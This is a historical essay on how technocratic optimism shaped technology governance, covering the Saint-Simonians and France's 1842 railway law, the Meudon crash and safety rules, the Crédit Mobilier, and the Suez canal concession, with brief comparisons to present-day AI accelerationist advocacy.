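# How technocratic optimism shaped the governance of new technologies, from the Saint-Simonians to AI acceleration

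## Technocratic optimism and the ways it reaches the law

Technocratic optimism is the belief that technical progress, led by experts or builders, will benefit nearly everyone, and that political checks on it should therefore be light. Versions of it have appeared in industrial countries since the early nineteenth century. The Saint-Simonians, followers of the French writer Henri de Saint-Simon, applied theirs to banking and railways. Some American engineers held a version between the world wars, and the officials who promoted civilian nuclear power held one in the 1950s. Since 2022 a loose network of investors, company founders and online writers has made similar arguments for developing artificial intelligence (AI) faster and regulating it less. Some of these movements led to laws, others left little behind, and several met organised opposition that sought to restrict the technology or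 its promoters.

Technocratic optimism joins a forecast to a political conclusion, and many people accept only the forecast. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Königs (2022) prefers a weaker definition, which requires only that technology make the world better, whether or not the result is a good world. Neither definition settles who should decide. A techno-optimist in either sense can want strict regulators, believing that good rules help technology do good. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticize a stronger view, which MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* describes as the notion that technological change automatically leads to better outcomes. They object that this view overlooks economic and political decisions. Anyone who wants very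 light checks has to assume that the benefits of technology are close to automatic.

Technocracy is a separate idea. (With a capital T, the word means the American movement of the 1930s.) The historian Antoine Picon defines it, in *French engineers and social thought, 18–20th centuries* (2007), as the tendency "to give precedence to technological competence over political legitimacy", and to rational administration over public debate. Technocracy in this sense takes some control away from the people. The engineer William Henry Smyth, whom historians usually credit with coining the term in 1919, meant something milder. In his formula, which *An Unbound Prometheus?* (2022) quotes, the people rule, and scientists and engineers work as "their servants" to put that rule into effect.

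Picon keeps the word for the twentieth century because, in his account, the Saint-Simonians' perfect society would have made technical competence yield to spiritual power. He is replying to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who traced modern technocratic ideals back to them. "Technocratic optimists" is therefore a safer name for the Saint-Simonians than "technocrats". Not every expert body rests on optimism about technology, either. Chatham House discusses the political scientist Peter Hall's "technocratic temptation", the impulse to leave important decisions to experts in agencies far from elections. Its examples are central banks and regulators, and a government can let economists set interest rates without holding any view about technology.

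### Planners and entrepreneurs

Technocratic optimists disagree about who should lead. One strand trusts experts and planning. Its adherents think trained people can understand society well enough to run it, and they see waste in both elections and markets. Jason Crawford, a writer who favours technological progress, suggests in *The lure of technocracy* (The Roots of Progress) that this outlook marked American attitudes from about the 1930s through the 1960s. He argues that people who had lived through the First World War and the Depression still wanted progress but no longer trusted voters or free markets to deliver it, so they looked to a technical elite. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on a handful of writers and organisations. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, once Saint-Simon's secretary, had made an earlier argument for expert rule, holding that history follows laws leading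 to a scientific age. *A Delayed Ideology* (Review of Democracy, 2026) argues that positivism, Comte's philosophy, took the definition of the future out of political conflict.

Adherents of the other strand trust entrepreneurs and markets, and see planners as opponents. Postrel (1998), in *The Future & Its Enemies*, divided politics into "dynamists", who expect progress from open-ended trial and error under predictable rules, and defenders of "stasis", including technocrats. Much of this strand's reasoning comes from Hayek, who argued that no central office can gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among buyers and sellers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, repeats the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He names central planning and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" as enemies, and lists Hayek and Postrel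 among his "patron saints". Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism.

Today's accelerationists belong mostly to the market strand, including Andreessen and most of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022 whose followers treat faster technological growth as a moral good. But in his manifesto Andreessen also praises a 1953 speech by an Atomic Energy Commissioner and what he describes as President Nixon's call for 1,000 nuclear power plants, and neither is an obvious example of free-market thinking. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, goes much further. According to The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026), he wants technology companies and the state to merge, with the Manhattan Project as the precedent. Sadowski and Selinger had already applied a classification of technocracy to the Californian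 industry in *Creating a taxonomic tool for technocracy and applying it to Silicon Valley* (2014).

Even with those exceptions, the difference between the strands limits what the older cases can teach about AI. Planners ask for an office, a budget or a statute, while market optimists often ask the state not to act. The nuclear promoters of the 1950s were largely public officials, whereas many of AI's promoters own or finance the companies concerned. Lessons about how an agency went wrong therefore don't apply directly to people who would rather have no agency. The strands share a narrower trait, the wish to keep ordinary political quarrels out of decisions about the direction of technology. Picon finds among the French engineers drawn to Saint-Simonianism a profound denial that political and social conflict could be fruitful, and Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not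 a political philosophy".

### Four routes from belief to rule

Technocratic optimism affects the law only when someone with authority acts on it, most directly when believers take public posts. Officials who write technical standards or decide which projects get money can act on their convictions without a new statute. In France after 1958, as Picon recounts, the state's corps of mining engineers launched a nuclear programme, while the roads and bridges administration planned new towns with an authority it had never had before. Picon adds that because French politicians already trusted the engineers, the engineers had less reason than some American systems analysts to want politics out of the way. A recent American example of believers taking public posts is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Donald Trump announced shortly after his election in 2024 with the entrepreneur Elon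 Musk at its head. American Affairs cited it as evidence against the old claim that the technology industry scorns public institutions.

Believers can also stay in private business and obtain legal privileges. With a concession, the state lets a private company build or run public works for a fixed term. With a guarantee, it promises investors a minimum return, or repayment if the venture fails. A liability cap limits what a company must pay for an accident. Guarantees and caps move risk from investors to the public. Optimists justify this by arguing that nearly everyone will gain from the railway or the reactor, so it is fair for everyone to carry part of the risk.

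How much risk a statute shifts depends on the figures in it. *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, puts the South Korean liability limit in 1975 at 3 billion won, or 6.2 million dollars. The government had raised it to 50 billion won by 2001, still far short of an American total of 10 billion dollars. Unless the legislature steps in, victims bear any damage above the cap. A privilege can still be worthwhile, since a useful railway may never find lenders without a guarantee. Picon argues that France's long-standing mixture of public initiative and private capital also helped privately employed engineers to maintain that they worked for the public good.

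Sometimes the law gives one agency a duty both to promote a technology and to regulate or control it, which lawyers call a dual mandate. The US Atomic Energy Commission had one for civilian reactors. The reason is usually practical, since in a new field the few people who understand the hazards tend to be the people building the machines. But when a safety question threatens the programme on which the agency's reputation depends, the managers promoting the technology also decide how much to spend on investigating the question and what to publish, and they can put promotion ahead of safety without acting in bad faith.

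Shared expectations work less visibly. Officials with no tie to a movement may take its picture of the future for granted, and so never seriously consider policies that do not fit it. Jasanoff and Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for such pictures. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, quotes Jasanoff's revised definition from 2015: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These are futures that people think they can reach through science and technology.

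One person's vision does not count as a sociotechnical imaginary until other people adopt it and start trying to make it real, according to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*. A manifesto is therefore at most a candidate. Institutions must also sustain the vision, for instance through budgets and agencies, and people must act it out in public. The 2009 version of the concept dealt with national projects, but Hendriks and colleagues note that the 2015 version also covers corporations and social movements, so it can be applied to AI companies.

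Jasanoff and Kim apply the idea to nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American governments presented the state as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant imaginary was "atoms for development", with reactors as a means to national growth. President Park Chung Hee's 1972 constitution contained an article calling for the promotion of science and technology in the service of the economy. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these outlooks shaped the two countries' very different responses to the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

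The influence of shared expectations is harder to prove. Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* explains that imaginaries are less explicit than policy agendas and less tied to particular issues. They therefore leave fewer traces in written records. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three visions of AI, including Andreessen's, and argues that each narrows the range of policies that people regard as viable. The paper acknowledges that it cannot say whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else. Because this gap is large, confident claims about shared expectations deserve more suspicion than those about any other route.

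### Evidence that a movement shaped a rule

Research has not settled how much movements shape laws, although movements like to claim credit for them and opponents like to assign blame. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the field and found that most studies show some influence for the largest movements, but that scholars had not addressed how much movements matter. Scholars were also revising an early assumption that whatever helps a movement gather supporters also helps it gain political influence. Well-attended meetings and newspaper coverage are therefore weak evidence that a movement shaped a law. Four kinds of evidence are more useful: the movement's people were present when the law was being made, the law uses the movement's wording, the timing fits, and the outcome was different where the movement was absent.

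Timing takes the least work to check and can end the inquiry at once, because the movement's ideas cannot have influenced a rule that legislators settled before those ideas were circulating. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to survive (Bennett, 2014, *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*). Passing gives the hypothesis only weak support, because a law that follows a campaign by six months may also follow an election or a bank failure.

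Minutes, letters and appointment lists can show that a movement's members were present when officials wrote a rule, and so had an opportunity to influence it. But the members may have lost the argument, and a movement's ideas can also reach officials through books, with no member present.

Wording is stronger evidence when it is distinctive. *Social Movements and "Social Security"* (2023), an article on the American old-age pension movement, points out that legislation carries categories, justifications and narratives as well as commands. So the search should extend beyond slogans to whom a law treats as deserving and the reasons it gives. A close match resembles what Bennett calls a smoking gun, which affirms a hypothesis without excluding other explanations. For example, drafters sometimes borrow a fashionable phrase for a law they had already decided to pass.

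Testing that possibility requires a comparison with a country, state or period where conditions were similar but the movement was absent. If the same rule appeared there, the movement was probably not necessary. Real cases never match this closely (the United States and South Korea differed in much besides their imaginaries), and BetterEvaluation, a resource on evaluation methods, warns that evidence rarely both confirms one explanation and rules out the rest, so most verdicts will have to be matters of degree.

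The market strand is harder to trace because, when its advocates succeed, a rule may never be passed, which leaves no text to search. Researchers then have to read vetoes, withdrawn bills and preemption clauses, by which federal law overrides state law, and rely more on comparison.

Different kinds of evidence about a group's influence on a law can conflict, as an invented case shows. A League for Air Taxis forms and campaigns for two years on the promise of flight for everyone. Parliament then caps what an air-taxi operator must pay after a crash, and the League announces a victory in its newsletter. Only the timing suggests that the League influenced the law. No member or ally of the League sat on the drafting committee or advised it, and the clause copies an old shipping law and contains none of the League's language. A neighbouring country with no such league adopted the same cap in the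 same year, because the same insurers had refused to offer unlimited cover in both countries. The insurers' refusal is the better explanation for the cap, but a historian who had only the newsletter would wrongly credit the League.

### Timeline of the cases

| Period | Case | Who was to lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1870 | The Saint-Simonians and the French railways | Engineers, industrialists and bankers |
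| 1833–1893 | The Suez and Panama canals | Promoters and their private companies |
| 1919–1945 | The American technocrats | Engineers |
| 1946–1979 | American nuclear power, including Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched at the United Nations on 8 December 1953 | A federal agency, with manufacturers and utilities |
| 1955–2012 | Nuclear power in France and Japan | State engineers, ministries and utilities |
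| 2022–2026 | Pro-acceleration advocacy on AI | Company founders and investors |

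## The Saint-Simonians and the French railways, 1825–1870

Claude-Henri de Saint-Simon died in Paris in May 1825, little noticed outside a small circle of disciples. For two decades he had predicted that scientists, artists and above all *industriels* would replace the nobles and soldiers who had run Europe. By *industriels* he meant everyone who produced something useful, from bankers to labourers, as opposed to the idle, who lived on rents and inherited rank. In his best-known passage he asked readers to imagine France losing its fifty leading physicists, its fifty leading chemists and so on through the useful professions. He thought this loss would cripple the country, whereas France could easily replace its princes and ministers. He counted engineers as producers and wanted two hundred of them in one chamber of a new parliament.

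His disciples, led by Prosper Enfantin and Saint-Amand Bazard, turned these ideas into a system and then into a religion. They complained that existing governments did little beyond preventing violence and theft. They foresaw a society in which administration would replace government and people of proven ability would organise production for everyone's benefit. Inheritance would end, and a network of banks would lend capital to whoever could use it best. Credit would finance railways, which would bring nations into such close contact that they would stop fighting, while trade would improve the condition of "the most numerous and poorest class".

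This was technocratic optimism of the planning kind. The Saint-Simonians had little respect for parliaments, which they accused of defending property owners, and the engineer Paulin Talabot wrote that progressive men felt the vanity of all current political theories. But they did not want a weak state. Nor were they egalitarians, since their slogan promised rewards according to ability and work. Drolet (2018), in *Michel Chevalier*, calls this a fatal flaw in their socialism because it left each person largely responsible for developing his own abilities.

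### The newspaper and the engineers

After the revolution of July 1830, the movement took over the newspaper *Le Globe*. Michel Chevalier, a mining engineer in his mid-twenties, edited it. The Saint-Simonians sent free copies to engineers and officers because Enfantin wanted the École polytechnique, the state's elite engineering school, to be the channel through which their ideas spread.

In early 1832 Chevalier published his Mediterranean System in the paper, a plan for joining Europe, North Africa and the Middle East by rail, canal and steamship. According to Drolet, the plan included more than 60,000 kilometres of railway. France then had a few short lines, mostly for coal, and horses had pulled the wagons on the oldest. Chevalier expected the network to revive the economies of Spain and Portugal and to turn the Mediterranean from a battlefield into a meeting place for East and West. In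 companion articles, other Saint-Simonians proposed paying for public works by cutting military spending.

Gallice (1994), in *Les ingénieurs saint-simoniens*, found that about fifty state engineers had worked to spread the Saint-Simonian doctrine. Sixteen belonged to the Mines corps, which had only 60 to 70 engineers in active service, and about thirty to the much larger Ponts et Chaussées, the corps responsible for roads, bridges and canals. Picon, in *Industrie et régénération sociale. Les polytechniciens saint-simoniens*, included army officers and found about sixty committed members and just over seventy sympathisers among the roughly 3,500 living graduates of the École polytechnique. Older accounts speak of hundreds of engineers, partly because historians mistook a file of letters to *Le Globe* from 97 former students of the school for a membership list, although some of the letters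 are openly hostile.

Gallice puts the size of the Ponts et Chaussées at about 280 and Picon puts it at 546, so the movement's share of that corps could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent, a small minority either way. Most of the recruits were between 25 and 30, and Gallice found almost none among senior officials. Many had joined because they were frustrated with slow promotion and pointless postings, such as Jean Reynaud's assignment by the Mines corps to Corsica, where he found no mines.

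Most of the movement's engineers cared more about public works than about the new religion. Charles Didion, a Ponts et Chaussées engineer, complained to Chevalier that the movement had two newspapers of the future and not one of the present. Bazard broke with Enfantin at the end of 1831, and Enfantin's preaching on marriage and free love then drove away many of the engineers who had stayed. In August 1832 a Paris court convicted Enfantin and Chevalier of offences against public morality, sentenced them to a year in prison and ordered the society to dissolve. The charges were unrelated to railways. The government also feared the movement's popularity and suspected it of playing a part in uprisings in Lyon and Paris.

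### Second careers

The state quickly forgave the engineers. Alexis Legrand, who directed the Ponts et Chaussées, wrote in 1834 that his administration had taken several of them back and had not regretted it. Chevalier broke with Enfantin while still in prison, which helped him win early release. He then recovered his rank and went to the United States on an official mission to study industry and transport. He became professor of political economy at the Collège de France in 1840, sat on Napoleon III's Council of State, and was the chief French author of the 1860 commercial treaty with Britain.

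Others went into railways. Émile Pereire, who had written for *Le Globe* with his brother Isaac, obtained the concession for a line from Paris to Saint-Germain in 1835. Three engineers from the movement, Gabriel Lamé, Émile Clapeyron and Stéphane Flachat, worked on the project, and the banker James de Rothschild helped finance it. Talabot built lines in the south and later ran the company that linked Paris, Lyon and Marseille, while Didion ran the Orléans company. Enfantin led an expedition to Egypt in 1833, hoping to cut a canal at Suez. He later returned to France and joined the board of the Paris–Lyon railway.

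Nearly two in three of the engineers whom Gallice traced were responsible for a railway line at some point. This may not reflect the doctrine's influence, since Gallice notes that railway companies recruited Ponts et Chaussées engineers in large numbers anyway. The proportion would be more informative alongside the same figure for engineers who had never read *Le Globe*. The early projects are better evidence, because Lamé, Clapeyron and Flachat were designing lines when, as Picon notes, the Ponts et Chaussées still saw little use for railways.

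### The law of June 1842

The French argued throughout the 1830s about who should build the country's main railway lines. In 1833 parliament paid for surveys, and in 1838 the deputies rejected a government plan for the state to build the trunk network. Private companies took on some of the routes, but several ran short of money in the depression that had begun in 1837. In 1840 the state rescued the Paris–Orléans company by guaranteeing its investors a 4 per cent return. The law of 11 June 1842 was a compromise between state and private construction. It set out the trunk lines, most of them running from Paris to the frontiers and the coasts, and divided the work and cost of each.

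| Stage | Who did it | Who paid under the 1842 law |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the land | The state | Departments and communes two thirds, the state one third |
| Earthworks, bridges, tunnels and stations | State engineers | The state |
| Ballast and rails | The company | The company |
| Locomotives and carriages | The company | The company |
| Running and maintaining the line | The company, under a lease that fixed maximum charges | The company, out of its receipts |
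| End of the lease | The state or a new company took over | The successor, which bought the rails and rolling stock at a valuation |

The state therefore paid for the parts that no one could move or resell, and the company paid for the parts that wore out. Taxpayers carried much of the risk of construction overruns, and shareholders carried the risk of too few passengers. Local authorities resented their share of the land costs, and parliament released them from it in 1845.

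The law set no standard lease length, so each agreement set its own. The company that won the line from Orléans to Bordeaux got just under 28 years, and the Nord company got 38. According to the encyclopedia article *Fampoux rail accident*, the state had already built the roadbed from Paris to Lille and the Belgian frontier, section by section, when the minister of public works awarded the Nord concession in September 1845 to a group of bankers headed by the Rothschilds. The law also allowed parliament to hand a whole line to private builders, and in the boom of the mid-1840s the Paris–Lyon company agreed to bear the full cost of its line. It could not raise the money, and the state took the line back in 1848.

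Short leases frightened lenders, who had to recover their capital before the line changed hands. After his coup of December 1851, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, soon to be Emperor Napoleon III, offered companies 99-year concessions and encouraged them to merge. In 1855, for instance, a dozen smaller companies merged to form the Ouest. By the end of the decade six large companies, each dominant in its own region, held most of the network: the Nord, the Est, the Ouest, the Paris–Orléans, the Paris–Lyon–Méditerranée and the Midi.

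A financial crisis in 1857 left these companies unwilling to build the branch lines that the government wanted. Agreements that parliament approved in 1859 split each company's system into an old, usually profitable network and a new, usually unprofitable one. Shareholders kept the old network's profits up to a fixed amount per kilometre, and anything above that went to cover shortfalls on the new lines. The state made up any remaining gap, so that the money invested in the new lines earned 4.65 per cent, including repayment of the capital, for fifty years. The companies had to repay the state with interest when profits recovered.

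In return the state got railways in places that private investors would have avoided. *L'État, les entreprises ferroviaires et leurs profits en France (1830-1860)* (Leclercq, 1990) describes how the state gradually obliged the companies to serve the whole territory on equal terms, with equal charges. France had about 3,500 kilometres of railway at the end of 1851. By the start of 1867 it had 14,213 kilometres in operation, according to *Matériel des chemins de fer* (Mathieu, 1867), an official report in a series that Chevalier directed. The optimists had been right that railways would spread quickly if the state shared the risk. But the peace they expected did not follow, and in 1870 Chevalier was the only senator to vote against war with Prussia.

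### Whose policy was it?

The Saint-Simonians could have influenced the 1842 law, since Chevalier published his plan ten years earlier. The law also somewhat resembles what the movement's engineers proposed. They thought in principle that the state should build everything, but they judged that the country was not ready, so they recommended a mixed system in which the state would subsidise private companies.

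However, the resemblance isn't distinctive. French governments had combined public engineers with private capital in the canal programme of the 1820s, before *Le Globe* took up the cause. The language of the 1842 law came from public works administration, and the law had nothing to do with universal association or the abolition of inheritance. The movement had also won over few senior officials. Legrand protected former Saint-Simonians but had his own plans for a national network. Chevalier influenced opinion through his books and lectures, but by then he was arguing in the ordinary language of liberal economics.

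Dunham (1941), in *How the First French Railways Were Planned*, doubts that anyone did much careful planning. He criticises historians who relied on statutes and parliamentary debates, and argues that the daily activities of the Ponts et Chaussées mattered far more than its director's speeches, as did the shortage of capital and the depression. Leclercq adds a political motive, the fear that the financial groups behind the companies would gain a monopoly over transport. Dobbin, in *Forging Industrial Policy* (1994), traces French railway policy to an older habit of relying on the central state to coordinate the economy. Comparison with other countries supports these explanations. Neither Baden nor Prussia had a Saint-Simonian movement of any size, yet Baden decided to build a state railway in 1838, and Prussia began to guarantee railway companies' interest in 1842.

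So the movement was probably not necessary for the 1842 law, but it supplied some of the people who made the law work. The case for its influence is stronger in the following decade, when its former members held more power. Jean-Martial Bineau, a mining engineer whom Gallice lists among the recruits, was minister of public works in 1849 and minister of finance in 1852, when the long concessions and mergers began. The Pereires and Talabot were negotiating with the state on behalf of railway companies. But they wanted roughly what any railway financier wanted, which makes it hard to separate the doctrine's influence from business interest.

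### The Meudon disaster and the safety rules

On Sunday 8 May 1842, while parliament was still debating the railway bill, an eighteen-car train crashed at Meudon as it carried 600 to 700 people back to Paris from a fountain display at Versailles. It was travelling unusually fast when an axle broke on the first of its two locomotives. Both engines left the rails, and the five leading cars piled up on top of them and caught fire. Railway staff had locked the cars from the outside. Carol (2023), in *Mass Death and Funerary Transition*, calls the crash the deadliest French railway disaster of the nineteenth century.

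Nobody knows how many people died. Rescuers took 41 bodies from the first car that evening, but the fire had burned for hours and may have destroyed others completely. Newspapers printed totals from about 40 to more than 150. Legitimists, who wanted to restore the previous royal line, accused the government's papers of hiding the true figure. The trial settled on 55, which Carol treats only as the official number.

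The court found neither the company nor its officers guilty of manslaughter and awarded no compensation. *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* (Fressoz, 2007) recounts that the experts contradicted one another about why a new axle of good iron had snapped. The company's lawyers argued that progress required heroic sacrifice, and compared the passengers, who had only bought train tickets, to the soldiers of Valmy and Austerlitz. The prosecutor replied that engineers were welcome to be heroes, but not by sacrificing passengers. The defence had borrowed the optimists' argument, although the Saint-Simonians did not own this line, which ran on the left bank of the Seine and competed with the Pereires' own route to Versailles.

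The disaster did not slow the railway bill, which became law less than five weeks later. Safety legislation took longer, and Parliament passed the *Loi sur la police des chemins de fer* on 15 July 1845. Much of it has no connection with Meudon. It required fences along the track and gates at level crossings, banned thatched roofs and haystacks within twenty metres of lines used by steam engines, and set the death penalty for sabotage that killed. The effect of the disaster and the failed prosecution is easier to see in two other articles. One punished negligence that caused a death on the railway with six months to five years in prison, compared with three months to two years under the ordinary penal code. The other made companies liable to the public for damage their directors and employees caused. A victim probably still had to show that somebody had caused the accident, the point on which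 the Meudon case had failed.

The operating rules in the ordinance of 15 November 1846 correspond more closely to what happened at Meudon, almost item by item. They restricted the use of a second locomotive on passenger trains and required one carriage without passengers behind the engines for each engine. Companies had to keep a register of every axle, with its origin, date of service and repairs. The fatal derailment at Fampoux, on the Nord line, in July 1846 must also have added to the pressure for these rules.

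France also regulated machines before Meudon. Fressoz describes compulsory safety rules for steam boilers from the 1820s, with yearly inspections by mining engineers and detailed inquiries after explosions. France would very likely have adopted a railway safety code without the disaster, though perhaps a later and less specific one. Meudon most clearly influenced the rules on engines, axles and the position of passengers. Companies also had to stop locking passengers in, although the ministry was still issuing instructions about door catches in 1855.

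### Financiers as targets, and Huzar's warning

Much of the opposition was about money. In an 1845 essay on railways and waterways, published in translation by Libertarian Labyrinth (2024), a writer who was apparently the socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon responded to the companies' claim that anyone could legally run a locomotive on their tracks. He replied that the law did allow this, but the companies had a monopoly in practice because few people had 100,000 francs for an engine and wagons. He concluded that only the state could protect consumers. He was promoting his own river-transport scheme, but ministers also feared monopoly, and that fear helped to justify their control over fares.

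Other critics turned the complaint against Jews. Alphonse Toussenel's *Les Juifs, rois de l'époque* (1845) presented railway concessions as proof that Jewish bankers had captured France. After the Fampoux accident, Georges Dairnvaell attacked James de Rothschild as "king of the Jews" in a pamphlet that sold widely. The facts of the Nord concession did not support the charge, since the company's founders included Hottinguer, Laffitte and Blount, none of them Jewish, and ministers and parliament set the terms. Antisemitic writers also grouped the Pereires, who were Jewish, with the Rothschilds, even when the two families were fierce competitors. The backlash influenced French political writing more than railway law, which did not become harsher to concession holders as a result.

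Eugène Huzar, a lawyer and republican who had studied medicine, raised a different objection in *La Fin du monde par la science*. He published it in April 1855, a month before the opening of the Paris Universal Exhibition, which Chevalier helped to organise. Huzar insisted that he was not an enemy of progress. He argued that scientists learn from experience, after the event, while their power to do damage keeps growing, so one day an experiment would go wrong on a scale that left no one to learn from it. He saw railway accidents as an early sign, because tiny causes now killed many people at once.

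In a sequel, *L'Arbre de la science* (1857), Huzar argued that scientists and promoters should have to prove that a canal, a mine or the clearing of a forest was harmless before they went ahead. He also proposed a world council of scientists to authorise dangerous work. Fressoz found that every major periodical reviewed the first book and that it had reached three editions by 1865, so readers in a supposedly confident age were willing to hear the argument. Some of Huzar's predictions have proved sound, such as that burning coal and felling forests would disturb the atmosphere within a century or two, but others were wrong, such as that the earth would tilt because miners had removed too much coal.

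If science cannot foresee the effects of new technology, no innovator could prove to Huzar's council that a project was harmless, so the council would have to refuse everything or approve some projects on incomplete evidence. Huzar partly admitted this, and expected the council only to delay the catastrophe. The council would also have given scientists enormous power, which made his remedy more technocratic than the railways that worried him. No French railway rule seems to have adopted his burden of proof. The safety code relied on inspection, operating rules and penalties, with lessons added after accidents.

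### The Crédit Mobilier

The Pereires came closest to putting the Saint-Simonian theory of credit into practice. Isaac had lectured and written on banking for the movement in the early 1830s. In November 1852 the brothers obtained government approval for the Crédit Mobilier, a joint-stock bank with a capital of 60 million francs. It was to sell its own bonds to small savers and invest the money in large enterprises, much as the movement's planned banks would have done. Saint-Simonian doctrine is much more firmly linked to the bank than to the 1842 law, because the bank's founders had described the idea twenty years earlier.

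For a few years the bank did extremely well. It helped finance the Midi and other French railways, lines in Austria, Spain and Russia, a transatlantic shipping company, and gas and omnibus services in Paris. It paid a dividend of about 40 per cent for 1855. Its success pushed older banks, including the Rothschilds', into larger industrial loans. But the government never let the bank sell long-term bonds on the scale the plan needed, so it relied on short-term deposits and on profits from trading shares in companies it had founded. It therefore needed a rising stock market.

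From the early 1860s the Crédit Mobilier lent heavily to a Pereire property company that was building new streets in Marseille and could not sell or let the buildings fast enough. The brothers doubled the bank's capital in 1866, but losses continued and the share price collapsed. In 1867 they resigned, which was the Bank of France's condition for helping. They blamed their rivals, who certainly had no wish to save them, but the bank would have been in trouble anyway, because it had put short-term money into unsold buildings. Shareholders lost most of their investment. The railways the bank had financed kept running, so its failure reflects how it was funded more than whether the lines were worth building.

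### Hayek's charge

In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), Friedrich Hayek criticized the Saint-Simonians for believing that people trained to design machines could design a society in the same way, a belief he opposed all his life. The École polytechnique was central to his account because it had produced so many of the movement's engineers. The historian Georg Iggers connected Saint-Simonian doctrine with Soviet totalitarianism, and Hannah Arendt compared the movement's propaganda with that of the Nazis.

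Picon disputes Hayek's account partly on numbers, citing about 130 members and sympathisers, far fewer than the hundreds of engineers Hayek describes. His larger objection is that Saint-Simonian doctrine ranked spiritual power above technical competence, which makes it closer to theocracy than to rule by experts. He also thinks it is unfair to compare the Saint-Simonians to totalitarians, because they wanted to free people and were reacting to a parliament that represented only the rich. Gallice partly agrees, arguing that the engineers wanted technicians in positions of influence but did not want technique to replace every social consideration.

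Even so, Picon concedes that the movement earned some of the criticism, because it addressed elites first and proposed planning the whole economy in the name of scientific and technical competence. Hayek thought later planners inherited their way of thinking from Saint-Simon's followers. Picon doubts that any single engineering mentality could have survived two such complicated centuries. He looks instead at the Mines and the Ponts et Chaussées, state engineering corps that kept recruiting from the same school and teaching their members to see themselves as impartial judges of the public interest. Those corps existed before Saint-Simon's disciples and outlived them by more than a century, long enough to plan France's nuclear programme. The 1842 law supports Picon's view, because the corps influenced the result far more than the movement did.

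## The Suez and Panama canals, 1833–1893

Prosper Enfantin reached Egypt in 1833 with about twenty followers, many of them engineers. He proposed that Egypt's ruler, the Ottoman viceroy Muhammad Ali, build a barrage to control the Nile and a ship canal through the isthmus of Suez. Muhammad Ali accepted the barrage but refused the canal, which would have drawn trade away from the overland route, where he collected duties, and given the European powers another reason to interfere in Egypt. Plague killed some of the Saint-Simonians working on the barrage, and Enfantin went home after about three years.

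In 1846 Enfantin founded a society to study the canal and ran it from his house in Paris. Its members included the railway builder Paulin Talabot, the British engineer Robert Stephenson and the Austrian engineer Alois Negrelli. Napoleon's engineers had reported that the Red Sea was nearly ten metres higher than the Mediterranean, but the society's surveyors found almost no difference, so a canal could run from sea to sea without locks. The members still disagreed about what to build. Negrelli thought a sea-level canal was possible, the French engineers wanted locks, and Stephenson predicted that a channel without a current would be a stagnant ditch. Egypt's next ruler had no interest in any of these plans.

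### How far Lesseps was a Saint-Simonian

Ferdinand de Lesseps was a diplomat with no training in engineering. As a young vice-consul in Egypt he had introduced Enfantin to Muhammad Ali and befriended the viceroy's son Said. When Said came to power in 1854, Lesseps consulted leading Saint-Simonians, borrowed their maps and hurried to Egypt. On 30 November Said gave him the exclusive right to form a canal company.

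Lesseps shared the movement's belief that great public works would bring nations together, but he never joined it and had no interest in its religion or its plans to abolish inheritance. He took over its idea for the canal, its survey results and some of its contacts. He named Enfantin and Talabot among the founders entitled to a share of the profits. But in *The Isthmus of Suez Question* (1855), a pamphlet for British readers, he traced the project to a conversation with Said in the desert, and in an 1870 lecture, *Histoire du Canal de Suez*, he credited his own studies between 1849 and 1854. Taboulet's article *Aux origines du canal de Suez* (1968) covers the resulting quarrel at length.

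The canal was a Saint-Simonian idea, but the Saint-Simonians would probably not have got it built. Enfantin admitted near the end of his life that "in my hands, the canal affair was a failure", and thought that it had needed someone with Lesseps's stamina. Lesseps was a friend of Said, spent years lobbying in London and Constantinople, and stuck to a direct route when Talabot preferred a longer one.

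### The Suez concession and its costs

Lesseps modelled the concession on those of the French railways. Under acts of 1854 and 1856, the company would run the canal for 99 years from its opening and then hand it to Egypt. Egypt would receive 15 per cent of the net profits, the founders 10 per cent and the shareholders 75 per cent. Ships of all nations would pay the same toll, at most 10 francs a ton. The company received state land free of charge and could import machinery without paying duty. At least four fifths of its workers had to be Egyptian. Work was not supposed to begin until the Ottoman sultan approved, but British diplomats delayed his approval for years, and Lesseps started digging in 1859 without it.

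In his 1855 pamphlet, de Lesseps promised that outside experts from five countries would judge his plan before he asked shareholders for money. He estimated that the canal would cost no more than 160 million francs and take six years to build. The commission he convened inspected the isthmus and approved a direct canal. It was not fully independent, because he had chosen its members, but it included British engineers whose government opposed the project.

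In November 1858 Lesseps offered 400,000 shares at 500 francs each. He refused the banks' terms and sold directly to small savers, the same public the Pereires had hoped would buy the Crédit Mobilier's bonds. About 21,000 French people bought roughly half the shares. Investors in Britain, Austria, Russia and the United States bought none. Said took the remaining shares and ended up with 44 per cent of the total, which cost more than his annual revenue.

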